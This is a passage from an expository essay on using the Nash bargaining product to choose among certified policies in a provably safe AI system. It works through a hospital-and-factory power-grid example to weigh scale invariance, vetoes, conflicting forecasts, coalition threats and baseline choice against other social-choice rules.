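On the grid, with a 10 percent risk of breakdown, the hospital would propose gains of about (6.43, 3.68) and the factory would propose (5.79, 4.08). With a 1 percent risk, the proposals are about (6.05, 3.97) and (5.98, 4.01). Whoever proposes first has an advantage, but it shrinks as the risk falls, and the outcome approaches Q.

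This is the best evidence for the rule as something parties would accept. If the hospital and the factory expect hard bargaining to end near Q anyway, neither has much reason to reject a system that takes them there directly. But the expectation depends on the details of the game:

- If the parties dislike waiting to different degrees, the outcome approaches a weighted Nash product that favours the more patient one. If the hospital discounts the future at twice the factory's rate, its gain on the grid falls from 6 to about 5.3, and the factory's rises from 4 to about 4.3.
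- If each round costs the parties a fixed amount instead, Rubinstein found that a player who goes first and has the lower cost gets the entire pie.
- With three players, almost anything can happen. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein present an example by Avner Shaked in which every division of the pie is an equilibrium, as long as one round of delay costs the players no more than half the value of their shares.

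For a designer, the unequal-patience case is the most troubling. A hospital may be impatient because its patients can't wait, which is a poor reason to give it less electricity. The bargaining theorists don't offer the model as moral guidance. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein wrote that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. The year before, Binmore had argued more bluntly that ethical decisions require comparing utilities between people, which Nash's axioms exclude, and that the Nash solution therefore "has no merit as an ethical concept". In his view, it predicts what self-interested people would agree to under ideal conditions, and whether anyone likes the result is irrelevant.

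### Averaging over people by multiplying

Garrabrant (2022) offers a defence aimed at the designer in *Geometric Rationality*, a series of posts on decisions that maximise a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers). He imagines someone who has to choose for a group without knowing which member they will turn out to be. A utilitarian in this position maximises the average of everyone's expected utility, while an egalitarian maximises the expected utility of the worst-off member. Garrabrant proposes maximising the geometric mean, with each person's utility measured from an agreed zero. On the grid, the geometric means are about 3.2 for P, 4.9 for Q and 2.4 for R. Taking a root doesn't change the order, so the geometric mean ranks policies the same way as the Nash product. If some identities are more likely than others, the probabilities become the exponents of a weighted product.

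His main argument is that the Nash solution reconciles the two older views, utilitarian and egalitarian. Given the zeros and the probabilities, one can always choose units of utility in which both views recommend the Nash solution. This follows from the inequality in Nash's proof. In the units that turn Q into (1, 1), no feasible point adds up to more than 2, so none has a higher average than Q. It also follows that no feasible point gives both parties more than 1, so none gives the worse-off party more than Q does.

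The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because one has to find the Nash solution before one can choose the units of utility that make the other two rules pick it. Garrabrant admits that he has no independent way of setting the units. A utilitarian who thinks that an hour without power is worse for a patient than for a furnace already has units in mind, and has no reason to replace them with ones chosen to make the rules agree. The argument should appeal more to a designer who has no such view and wants a solution both camps can accept. It also does little to show that the parties would accept the result, because the hospital already knows which party it is.

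Multiplying also has a consequence that some theorists reject. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) considers an arbitrator who must give one indivisible item to one of two people. Giving it to either person outright has a Nash product of zero, while a coin toss has a product of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the Nash rule selects the coin toss. But an arbitrator who follows the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty values the toss at the average of its two results. An average can't exceed both of the values being averaged, so this arbitrator could be indifferent to the toss but could never strictly prefer it to both outright options.

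Garrabrant accepts this and gives up that part of the standard theory for groups. In his example, a married couple choosing between Boston, which the husband prefers, and Atlanta, which the wife prefers, would move to Boston. Then the husband gets an 80 percent chance of a job in California that he would love. The couple agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the plan as a whole already favours him so much. The chance of the California job thus affects where they live even if he doesn't get it. The standard theory forbids this, but Garrabrant considers it fair.

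Peitler keeps the standard theory instead. He suspects that coin tosses appeal to people partly because they break ties and restrain biased arbitrators, and he points out that a rational arbitrator can value them for either reason. His axioms lead to a different rule, which rescales each party's utility to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at that party's best available outcome and then maximises the sum. He has to weaken Nash's independence axiom to derive this rule.

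With all three policies available, both rules choose Q for the grid. Peitler's sums are about 1.17 for P, 1.27 for Q and 1.10 for R. If Q failed verification, the Nash rule would choose a lottery with about a 54 percent chance of P and otherwise R, which gives the factory an expected gain of 3.3. Peitler's rule would choose P, which gives the factory a gain of 1.

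## What does it mean that no comparison between people is needed?

If the factory reported its utilities in different units, the utilitarian sum would lead to a different choice, but Peitler's rule and the Nash rule would not. This is a problem for the utilitarian sum if nobody can say which units are correct.

### Why there is no common unit

The gains of the hospital and the factory are calculated from each party's own choices among lotteries. An interviewer could learn the ratios between each party's own gains more precisely by asking about more lotteries. But no answer would show how one unit of the hospital's utility compares with one unit of the factory's, because each party only compares outcomes for itself.

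We can't compare the parties' utilities by watching what they do, either. Alamdari and colleagues point out that software can infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, but that doubling all the rewards would lead to the same behaviour. They call adding up such functions a "naïve" way to combine several people's wishes.

The worry is much older than AI. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote that one might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears as add one man's happiness to another's (quoted in Binmore, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, 2009). The economist William Stanley Jevons saw no means of comparing the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another (quoted in Narens and Luce, 1983).

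### Whoever sets the units sets the outcome

Suppose we multiply the factory's utilities by ten. Its preferences stay the same, but two of the three rules below give a different result.

| Rule | Factory's utilities as given | Factory's utilities times ten |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | P (11, against 10 for Q and 7 for R) | R (61, against 46 for Q and 20 for P) |
| Egalitarian solution | A lottery between Q and R, with gains of about 4.57 each | P, with gains of 10 each in the new units |
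| Nash product | Q (24, against 10 for P and 6 for R) | Q (240, against 100 for P and 60 for R) |

Much smaller changes to the multiplier can change which policy maximises the sum. P does if the multiplier is below 4/3, Q if it is between 4/3 and 2.5, and R above that. A drafter who writes the sum into a formal specification has to choose a multiplier, if only by leaving it at 1, and that choice determines which party gets its favourite policy. A verifier would not catch a bad choice, because it could give a valid proof that P maximises the sum with one multiplier or that R does with another.

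If the outcome depends on the scale of the parties' numbers, they have a reason to misreport them. The factory would gain by inflating its numbers under the sum, and by shrinking them under the egalitarian solution, where a party with small gains looks badly off. Dividing them by six would get it R under the egalitarian solution. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same incentive among drivers who want to use a priority lane. If the system goes by absolute urgency, drivers will exaggerate theirs, so a system that elicits honest answers has to ignore the scale.

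Changing the units of one party's utility multiplies every Nash product by the same number, so the same option still has the highest product. Aldridge proves this for any number of parties in *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026). Subtracting each party's baseline utility removes the effect of where its zero is set. If software multiplied the raw utilities instead, adding 10 to all the hospital's numbers would change the choice from Q to a lottery with a 60 percent chance of R.

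This protects only against changes of scale. If the factory claimed that R was worth 7.5 to it instead of 6, and reported P and Q truthfully, the Nash rule would choose a lottery with about a 3 percent chance of R. The factory's true gain would rise from 4 to about 4.06. Aldridge's method for matching people with objects has the same weakness. It discards the scale of each report, but in one example a participant still gets a better object by misstating which features matter to them.

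### Could a standard scale fix the sum?

An obvious fix is to put everyone's utilities on a standard scale before adding them, but there are several ways to do that, and they can give different results. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) treats each stakeholder's priorities as a list of weights, scales each list to a vector of length one, and averages them. It acknowledges that this "requires fixing a common normalization" and that one could instead make each person's weights add up to one.

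Suppose one person cares only about the years of life a transplant would add, and another cares equally about added years and time spent waiting. If each person's weights are scaled to form a vector of length one, the average gives added years about 2.4 times as much weight as waiting time. If each person's weights are scaled to add up to one, the average gives added years three times as much. The order of some pairs of patients in the queue would therefore depend on which method the programmers used.

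Putting utilities on a standard scale before adding them can also produce a deal that one side should refuse. Treutlein considers dividing each party's utilities by their variance, so that everyone's vary equally. In his two-player example, both players get 0 without a compromise. Maximising the sum of the scaled utilities selects an outcome worth −1 to the first player and 3 to the second, so the first player would be better off without the deal.

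### What each rule has to know

Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, set out which comparisons different rules depend on, using classical results by the economist Amartya Sen and others. They require the group to prefer whatever everyone prefers, and to rank any two outcomes using only the parties' utilities from those two. The kind of comparison available then largely determines the rule:

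- If one can tell who is worse off, but not by how much, the rule must make the worst-off party as well off as possible.
- If one can compare the sizes of gains and losses between parties, the rule must be a sum, possibly a weighted one.
- If each party's utilities come from its own choices among lotteries and cannot be compared with anyone else's, no rule meets the requirements.

The last result does not apply to the Nash product, which also uses a fixed benchmark that no party prefers to any of the available outcomes. If the ranking of two outcomes may depend on this benchmark, the only rule left is a Nash product measured from it. The parties' exponents can differ unless the rule must also treat the parties alike. According to Elokda and colleagues, the benchmark makes trade-offs possible because the rule can compare each party's improvement with that party's own starting point.

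So nobody has to supply a comparison between the hospital and the factory, but the rule still produces one. It chooses Q, as would a weighted sum in which each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain at Q. The weights are 1/6 for the hospital and 1/4 for the factory, and the weighted sums are about 1.92 for P, 2 for Q and 1.67 for R. One unit for the factory therefore counts as much as 1.5 units for the hospital. If the factory's utilities are multiplied by ten, its weight falls to 1/40, which cancels the change.

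Some such exchange rate is unavoidable. As Treutlein notes, every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so any rule that selects such a point implies a set of weights. A utilitarian bases the weights on a judgement about people, whereas the Nash rule derives them from the baseline and the available policies. This is less arbitrary than letting a drafter choose them, but it can look odd. If Q failed verification, for example, the rule would select a lottery between P and R, and the exchange rate would rise from 1.5 to 1.8 even though the hospital's and the factory's preferences had not changed.

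Another argument for the Nash product should appeal to people who believe in a correct common unit but don't know what it is. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, suggests that in any dispute, the utilities might have a scale on which adding and equalising them both make sense. We could then require a rule to give each party at least the smaller of what it would get from the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions on that scale. For two parties, the Nash solution is the only rule that always does this, among scale-invariant rules whose outcomes don't jump when the dispute changes slightly. This makes it a reasonable hedge for a designer who is unsure of the units. With three or more parties, no scale-invariant rule can guarantee this.

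### Blindness to need

Suppose the hospital needs the reserve to keep patients alive, and its true stakes are a thousand times larger than we assumed. Its utilities become 10,000, 6,000 and 1,000, and the Nash rule still chooses Q. The rule would also choose Q if the hospital cared very little, as long as the hospital made the same choices among lotteries. Scale invariance prevents the factory from gaining by exaggerating its stakes, but it also means that the hospital's greater need has no effect on the outcome.

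Rachmilevitch defends this. When two people divide something, and their utilities measure how much each would pay for it, scale invariance means that neither person's share depends on how intensely the other wants it. Nobody loses out merely for being willing to pay less. That seems right when someone would pay less because they have little money, but wrong when one party wants something more because of greater need. Even in the first case, bargaining between a rich person and a poor one raises other doubts about the rule's fairness.

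*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a post on an online forum, gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide tokens that are worth different amounts to them. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both ignore this difference. The post argues that the real mistake was leaving money out of the feasible set. If payments were allowed, Bob could take all the tokens and pay Alice. A hospital with an urgent need could likewise pay the factory to shut down, but then the hospital's protection would depend on its budget. Elokda and colleagues argue that people often reject payment for public resources such as roads and electricity for this reason.

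Their alternative is to compare each party's need with its own need at other times. Suppose a grid has one block of spare power a day. The factory values it at 1 every day, while the hospital values it at 10 in an emergency, which happens one day in ten, and at 1 otherwise. A daily coin toss gives the hospital an average gain of 0.95 and the factory 0.5. Maximising the Nash product of the long-run averages gives the hospital the power in every emergency and the factory the power on every other day. The hospital's average gain rises to 1 and the factory's to 0.9. Multiplying all the hospital's values by a hundred would not change this allocation.

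This works because the hospital's need varies. A hospital that had an emergency every day would get power on half the days, the same as the factory. Elokda and colleagues acknowledge that, for decisions made only once, the Nash product overlooks many differences between people and often allocates resources at random.

### The case for comparing people

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people can and should compare one another's utilities. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wanting to know which of his friends would enjoy it most. Officials face the same kind of question when they decide whom to help. People differ in genes, education and experience, but Harsanyi assumed that the same psychological laws connect these things to satisfaction in everyone. On that assumption, a comparison is an estimate of something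 real, so it can be wrong and still be meaningful. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging how much others enjoy an abstract art form that he doesn't enjoy himself, but he thought few public decisions depend on them.

Harsanyi had also given the standard argument for adding utilities. In its usual form, it assumes that every individual and the group follow expected utility theory, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this result to justify adding users' utilities when developers train language models on human feedback.

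Harsanyi's theorem shows that the weights exist but doesn't supply them. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi made the objectivity of the weights depend on how much one knows about the individuals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities as an ideal may often do better with other rules in practice.

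Sen's results rule out an acceptable ranking when there are neither comparisons between people nor a benchmark. They also suggest that ethics needs such comparisons. Binmore agrees, writing that rational ethics would have "little or no substantive content" if utilities could not be compared at all.

A defender of the Nash product can accept all of this and still want the estimates left out of a specification, on the grounds that a contested comparison is worse than none. The hospital and the factory would each have a reason to dispute the estimates, and any multiplier the drafters chose would gain the authority of a mathematical proof. Shilov and colleagues warn that too much comparability can overstate how legitimate the comparisons are, but also that too little can prevent meaningful trade-offs.

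The defence is convincing for two similar factories but much weaker for a hospital and a factory, because hardly anyone would dispute that a ventilator needs power more than a furnace does. A rough estimate of how the two needs compare would be closer to the truth than a rule that treats them as incomparable. The designer could instead put the clearest needs into the safety specification, for example as a strict limit on the risk that the intensive care unit loses power, and leave only the remaining benefits to bargaining.

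That limit would be a judgement about whose interests matter more. Choosing the baseline, the exponents and the list of parties also involves such judgements. Elokda and colleagues would allow the exponents to favour emergency carers over ordinary drivers. Counting the hospital's doctors and patients as two parties with identical preferences would have the same effect as doubling the hospital's exponent.

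### Bargaining from directions only

The Nash rule still needs good measurements of each party's attitude to risk. Suppose the software that estimates the factory's utilities reports their square roots by mistake, so that 1, 4 and 6 become 1, 2 and about 2.45. The factory's ranking of the policies is unchanged, but the Nash rule now chooses a lottery with a 25 percent chance of P and a 75 percent chance of Q, which reduces the factory's true gain from 4 to 3.25.

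Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, warn that such distortions can arise when software infers utilities from people's comparisons of options, or when parties exaggerate. People may also know what they want but be unable to put numbers on it, or prefer to keep the numbers private. The paper therefore studies a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. The mediator can estimate that direction by asking the party whether they prefer a slightly different proposal.

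A mediator who knows only which direction each party wants to move can't find the Nash solution. Suppose two parties must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. The first wants 0 and has a cost of x², the second wants 1 and has a cost of (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. The Nash solution is 0.5. If the first party's cost is x⁴ instead, the Nash solution moves to about 0.6. In both cases the first party wants a lower number and the second a higher one, so the mediator can't tell the cases apart. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also moves, so the mediator can't find it either.

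Simply adding the two directions would also fail, because they cancel out everywhere between 0 and 1 and the mediator would stop at whatever number it started from. Gupta and colleagues instead weight each direction by how far the current proposal is from that party's favourite. The party that is farther away has more influence, so the process settles at 0.5 in both cases.

In a test of the proposed method, ten simulated agents had to agree on their positions in a plane. Squaring the costs of half the agents (keeping the signs) shifted the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions heavily in favour of that half, while the proposed method's solution remained balanced.

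This method compares distances instead of utilities, but choosing how to measure distance is also a judgement. If the hospital wants a reserve of 100 megawatts and the factory wants none, the method picks 50, however much either side would suffer from a shortage. If the engineers described the same choice by the probability of a shortage, the halfway point would generally be a different reserve. The method also doesn't use the baseline, so it could leave one party worse off than it would be without an agreement.

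## Does the Nash product give every party a veto?

The Nash rule gives each party a veto over policies that would leave it below its baseline, but this veto comes from a separate ban on losses rather than from multiplying the gains. Among the remaining policies, the product gives extra weight to parties that gain little, but it doesn't give them a veto.

### The constraint and the product

If a policy left the hospital 5 units worse off and the factory 6, its Nash product would be 30, which is more than Q's 24, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. Both parties would prefer Q, so Pareto optimality would still exclude this policy. With three parties, it might not exclude a policy that harms two of them. Suppose the neighbourhood around the factory joins the talks. Under one policy, the hospital gains 10 and the factory and the neighbourhood each lose 3, for a product of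 90. Under another, all three gain 4, for a product of 64. A program that only maximised the product would choose the first policy, so it also needs Nash's restriction to points that leave nobody below the baseline. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains imposes the same restriction, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

One could add the same restriction to the utilitarian sum, but the two rules could still differ when a party gains nothing. If P gave the hospital 12 and the factory 0, nobody would lose, and the restricted sum would choose P because its total is 12 and Q's is 10. The Nash rule would still choose Q, because the Nash product of P would be zero. Under the Nash rule, a small improvement for a party counts ten times as much when that party's gain is 0.1 as when it is 1.

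This priority comes with a guarantee that each party gets at least 1/n of the most it could gain without leaving anyone else below the baseline, where n is the number of parties. Nash's proof showed that if each party's gains are rescaled so that the Nash solution is (1, 1, …, 1), the gains at any feasible point add up to at most n. So no party can get more than n unless another falls below the baseline, and the Nash solution gives each party 1. The hospital is sure of at least 5 and the factory of at least 3. With a hundred parties, each is guaranteed only 1 percent of its maximum.

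A veto is appealing in a safety setting because a policy can harm people who never asked for the system. It also limits the damage from bad measurements. If an error inflates the hospital's utilities a thousandfold, maximizing the sum of utilities can justify almost any harm to the factory, but a veto still protects the factory as long as its own utilities are measured correctly. The coalition davidad hoped for also needs willing members, who have little reason to accept a rule that might leave them worse off.

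### A gain on average can be a loss in fact

The numbers in the table are expected gains. The hospital's 6 units from Q could come from a 99 percent chance of gaining 7 and a 1 percent chance of losing 93. The hospital's utilities already reflect how bad that loss would be, so it has accepted the gamble. But the veto applies before anyone knows the outcome, so patients who live through a year when the loss occurs can't use it.

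The Nash rule can itself add such risks. Suppose a fourth certified policy, T, gives the hospital a gain of −2 and the factory a gain of 12. The hospital would veto T if it were proposed alone, but the Nash rule would choose a lottery with a 37 percent chance of T and otherwise P, because the expected gains, about 5.5 for the hospital and 5.1 for the factory, have the largest product. If the lottery selects T, the hospital ends up worse off than without a deal. Designers could prevent this by allowing only policies that harm nobody in expectation into the lottery, which would bring the choice back to Q.

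That repair does not cover storms or equipment failures. For those, the safety specification could cap the chance that the hospital ends up below its baseline, for example at one in a thousand. This is more practical than banning every possible loss, which would exclude nearly all policies. A verifier could check the cap, and the risky version of Q would fail. Kolly and Segerie describe another safeguard in davidad's plan: the system's main policy runs for a limited time, such as a week, after which people can start the process again if they dislike the result. This would give each party repeated chances to object, though a week may be too late for a patient on a ventilator.

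### Agreement that rests on contradictory forecasts

An expected gain also depends on whose world model is used to calculate it. In the earlier case, the hospital puts the chance of a harsh winter at 80 percent and the factory puts it at 20 percent. Under policy V, the hospital gains 10 in a harsh winter and loses 12 in a mild one, while the factory gains 10 in a mild winter and loses 12 in a harsh one. By its own world model, each party expects a gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12, or 5.6. The product is about 31, so the Nash rule ranks V above Q, and neither party objects.

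However, the hospital gains from V on average only if the chance of a harsh winter is above about 55 percent, and the factory only if it is below about 45 percent, so there is no probability at which both gain on average.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement, in which people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons, spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants modern life to replace the old ways and thinks the bridge will make that happen. The other group loves the old ways and thinks the bridge will add a little convenience without disturbing them. Mongin argues that the outside organisation that would pay for the bridge shouldn't use this agreement to justify building it.

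His algebra shows how the disagreements cancel. Let policy a lead to outcome c if event E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, and let policy b do the opposite. For a person with probabilities P and utilities U, the advantage of a over b is

(P(E) − P(not E)) × (U(c) − U(c′)).

If someone thinks E is likely and prefers c, both factors are positive, so their product is positive. The product is also positive if someone thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′, because both factors are then negative.

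One could reply that the parties are entitled to make their own mistakes. Mongin partly allows for this by separating the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that political decisions are legitimate because the people made them. He thinks spurious agreement is a problem for sovereignty too, but doesn't think it calls sovereignty into question. So V may be acceptable if the veto is a right to decide, but it is a failure if the veto is meant to protect the parties from harm, because one of them will lose 12 units whatever the weather.

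Economists have proposed tests that V fails, including one by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They require both that everyone prefers an option and that some shared belief could justify the preference for each of them. They argue that tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, illustrate the waste with two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural or an artificial filling. Each is 90 percent sure of being right. They have to cut the pillow open to find out, and they split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, but together they are certain to lose $50. Their 2014 paper with the same title calls an allocation inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the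 parties' beliefs. V is inefficient in this sense if the weather doesn't affect the gains from Q and R. When the probability of a harsh winter is above about 27 percent, both parties do better with Q than with V, and when it is lower, both do better with R than with V.

Designers could avoid the problem by imposing one world model on everyone. But a hospital that distrusts the model might then have to accept a policy it expects to lose from, so it would no longer control its own veto. Mongin also describes a theorem that applies when people differ in both probabilities and utilities. A decision-maker with a single set of each cannot in general respect all their unanimous preferences without copying one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

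Even agreement about probabilities can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, note its colour and put it back. They know that nearly all the balls are black, and neither sees the other's draw. Both report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. Each would report this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer can infer that both drew white and the total is even. If they hear each other's reports, they can infer this too and correct their forecasts. The hospital and the factory should therefore exchange forecasts, and preferably the evidence behind them, before the solver uses their models.

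### Requiring a gain under every model

A stricter veto would let a party refuse any policy that harms it under at least one plausible model. Davidad's plan already includes tools for this. Kolly and Segerie explain that the world model would be a collection of competing models, with no probability assigned to each. They propose using infra-Bayesianism, an extension of probability theory that can calculate the expected result under the least favourable model in the collection.

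Suppose a policy gives the hospital a utility of 5 in a harsh-winter model and 9 in a mild-winter model, while the baseline gives it 4 and 10. The policy's worst case is 1 better than the baseline's, but the hospital loses 1 if the mild-winter model is right. To protect it under every model, the solver has to calculate the gain separately in each one before taking the smallest. The Nash rule can then multiply these worst-case gains as usual, and changing a party's units still doesn't affect the choice.

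In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study people who accept a change only if it is at least as good for them under every probability they consider plausible. Two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and Bob the reverse. Both consider any probability between 20 and 80 percent plausible for the state that favours Ann. Each one's expected utility ranges from −50 to 10, so neither accepts the reform.

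Neither the hospital nor the factory can rule out that the reform would benefit it, since each has at least one plausible probability that makes the reform attractive. It therefore matters whether an undecided party counts as refusing or consenting. If the two had to prove that a policy would harm them before they could block it, a reform like this one could pass even though no single probability makes it good for both. Kurata and Nakamura study a related principle, under which society may not judge the status quo at least as good as a reform when no individual is sure of this. They show that unless people share one exact probability estimate, a society that follows this principle can respect the tastes of only one person.

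The worst-case test blocks V if the parties' beliefs overlap. If the hospital considers probabilities from 40 to 80 percent plausible, its worst-case gain from V is −3.2, and it refuses. If it considers only 70 to 90 percent plausible, and the factory only 10 to 30 percent, each has a worst-case gain of 3.4 and both accept. Overlap matters because a policy that benefits each party under all of its own probabilities must benefit everyone under any probability they share. According to Kurata and Nakamura's summary of a theorem by Danan and colleagues, society can respect every such agreement and still give weight to everyone's tastes only if at least one probability distribution is plausible to everyone.

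The test can also block good policies. Suppose the hospital's expected gain of 6 units from Q is a weighted average of 9 under a model it considers 75 percent likely and −3 under another. A worst-case veto would exclude Q. Such a policy can sometimes pass as part of a lottery. If another policy gave the hospital −3 under the first model and 9 under the second, an even lottery between the two policies would give it an expected gain of 3 under both models. But adding models to the collection can lower the worst-case gains and never raise them. A policy that passes could also still harm a party if the collection omits the correct model.

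### When one party can block everything

Suppose P, Q and R each make a little extra noise, which lowers the neighbourhood's utility by 0.001 units. The neighbourhood vetoes all three, and the hospital and the factory are left with the baseline. Because the rule doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utility, it gives no basis for treating the loss as trivial. The others could offer compensation, but that would reward the neighbourhood for exaggerating.

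Vetoes become less workable as the number of parties grows. If each of 100 parties independently had a 1 percent chance of losing from a given policy, the policy would have a 37 percent chance of harming nobody. With 1,000 parties, the chance would be about 0.004 percent. Davidad's aim of making all citizens better off is therefore far harder to achieve than an agreement between two institutions.

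Some policies harm nobody but don't help everybody. If the neighbourhood stays exactly at its baseline under P, Q and R, every Nash product is zero, and all three policies tie with no deal. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, exclude this case, as Nash did, by assuming that some outcome is strictly better for everyone. When that assumption fails and lotteries are available, at least one party can't gain from any acceptable policy. If every party could gain from some acceptable policy, a lottery over those policies would give everyone an expected gain. A sensible repair is to leave the parties that can't gain out of the product but keep their vetoes. On the grid, the rule then chooses Q again.

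However, the repair makes the outcome change abruptly. Suppose the neighbourhood gains very slightly from R and nothing from P or Q. The product now includes it, and however small its gain is, the rule chooses a lottery with a 71 percent chance of R and a 29 percent chance of P. The hospital's expected gain falls from 6 to 3.6. The neighbourhood barely cares, yet it has changed the outcome more than most people would think reasonable, without using its veto. It has this influence because the product gives priority to parties near the baseline.

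### Blocking power that grows with the group

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, by Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), offers an alternative in which one objector usually can't stop everything. The paper, from Brill's ARIA-funded project, is about which options a society should consent to, leaving the final choice among them for later. One of its examples is deciding which actions an autonomous energy grid may take without human approval. Each voter supplies a utility for every option and marks which options are acceptable. The result can include all, some or none of the options.

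Dong and colleagues give three reasons for blocking an option:

- Too few voters accept it.
- It imposes a disproportionate cost on a minority.
- A clearly better option exists.

For the second reason, they propose the Disapproval Veto Core, which adapts work by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group of s voters out of n can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than a 1 − s/n share of the options to it. With 100 voters and 10 options, 25 voters can block an option if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer at least eight others. A single voter can't block anything, because they would have to prefer more than 99 percent of the options to it.

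If the hospital and the factory are the only voters, each is half the electorate and can block the option it likes least. Suppose both consider a gain of 1 unacceptable and anything above 2 acceptable. The hospital blocks R, the factory blocks P, and only Q remains. If both accept any gain at all, all three policies remain and the parties still need a rule for choosing among them.

The Disapproval Veto Core protects minorities but can let through options that hardly anyone accepts. Dong and colleagues therefore also propose the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of voters who accept the option, instead of with the whole electorate. A group of s voters out of n can then be sure of blocking a share s/(n − s) of the options, reaching all of them when s is half the electorate. With 100 voters, this raises the share from 10 to 11 percent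 for a group of 10 and from 40 to 67 percent for a group of 40. No option survives if more than half the voters reject it. But the rule can leave no options at all, because its guarantee exceeds s/n, which Moulin showed is the most blocking power a rule can give every group while always leaving at least one option.

Dong and colleagues tested these rules on five datasets: rankings of AI-written answers to ethical questions, political surveys, priorities for kidney patients, preferences about self-driving cars, and simulated elections. The Disapproval Veto Core let through an option that fewer than half the voters accepted in 52 of the 319 cases about AI answers, and in every political, kidney and self-driving-car case. In the political surveys, typically only 4 percent of voters accepted the least accepted option that it let through.

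A simple majority threshold had the opposite weakness. In 37 of the 60 kidney cases and 50 of the cases about AI answers, it let through options that a minority should have been able to block. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both problems in all five datasets. But it often admitted options that some voters rejected, even when other options were acceptable to everyone. This happened in all 60 self-driving-car cases. To prevent it, Dong and colleagues add a final round of majority comparisons between the surviving options. The resulting rule satisfies all three principles. They assume throughout that voters answer honestly, so the tests don't show how the rules would perform if a group exaggerated its objections.

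Proportional blocking suits thousands of citizens better than the Nash veto does, but it is a worse fit for one hospital. If the hospital were one of a hundred customers with equal votes, it couldn't block a policy that put its patients at risk. A designer might use collective consent to narrow the list and the Nash rule to choose from it, while protecting critical users in the safety specification. However, the usual theory of the Nash rule assumes that a mixture of two approved policies is also approved, which may not be true here. Dong and colleagues note that the set of approved options can be non-convex when the options form a continuous range.

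### Groups that can leave together

The Nash solution gives a veto only to individual parties, so it doesn't stop the hospital and the factory from leaving together to build a private grid. Vohra and Ray extend Nash's axioms to such threats. Their solution still maximises the product of individual gains, but only over agreements that no group would abandon. A group's alternative therefore changes the result only if the group would otherwise leave, whereas an individual's baseline enters the product directly.

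Suppose three players can divide 1 unit, and players 1 and 2 could get 0.8 between them without player 3. All the baselines are zero, so the ordinary Nash solution gives each player a third. Players 1 and 2 would then leave and take 0.4 each. In Vohra and Ray's solution, one of them gets 0.4 and the other gets 0.3, the same as player 3. The pair then stays together with player 3, because the player with 0.4 would gain nothing by leaving. The theory doesn't determine which of the two gets 0.4. If the pair could get only 0.6 on its own, leaving would be no threat, and everyone would again get a third.

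A party may also gain by refusing to join an agreement if the others can carry on without it. In Vohra and Ray's example of three identical countries that can reduce pollution, each country gets about 2.67 if they all act alone and 3.46 if all three cooperate and share equally. Full cooperation passes the Nash veto because every country does better than it would if all acted alone. But if one country leaves, the other two still find it worthwhile to cooperate with each other, and the country that left gets about 3.50 because it benefits from their efforts. All three have the same incentive to leave, so the full agreement collapses.

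In another of their examples, three firms race to make a discovery. If research is much more productive when firms pool their efforts, two firms working together can easily beat the third, so a firm does badly if it is left out. The full partnership survives, but it has to pay its members unequally to keep any two from leaving. Davidad's coalition could face either situation. A company might stay out to benefit from the others' caution, or join because it fears being left behind. Promising everyone a better deal than the status quo doesn't determine which will happen.

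## Where does the baseline come from, and who can move it?

Promising to make everyone better off than the status quo assumes that the status quo is the right baseline. Under the Nash rule, the baseline determines which policies someone would veto because they would lose by them, and it also affects which of the remaining policies is chosen.

### How the choice moves with the baseline

Suppose the factory would be 10 units worse off without a deal than we assumed, and nothing else changes. Its gains from P, Q and R rise from 1, 4 and 6 to 11, 14 and 16. The Nash products become 110, 84 and 16, so the solution changes from Q to P, and no lottery has a higher product. Measured from the original baseline, the factory's gain falls from 4 to 1.

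The certified policies and both parties' preferences among them have not changed. The factory does worse because it now has more to lose if the talks fail. Before, it would lose 3 of its 4 units of gain in moving from Q to P, or 75 percent. Now it would lose 3 of 14, or 21 percent, while the hospital's gain would still rise by 67 percent.

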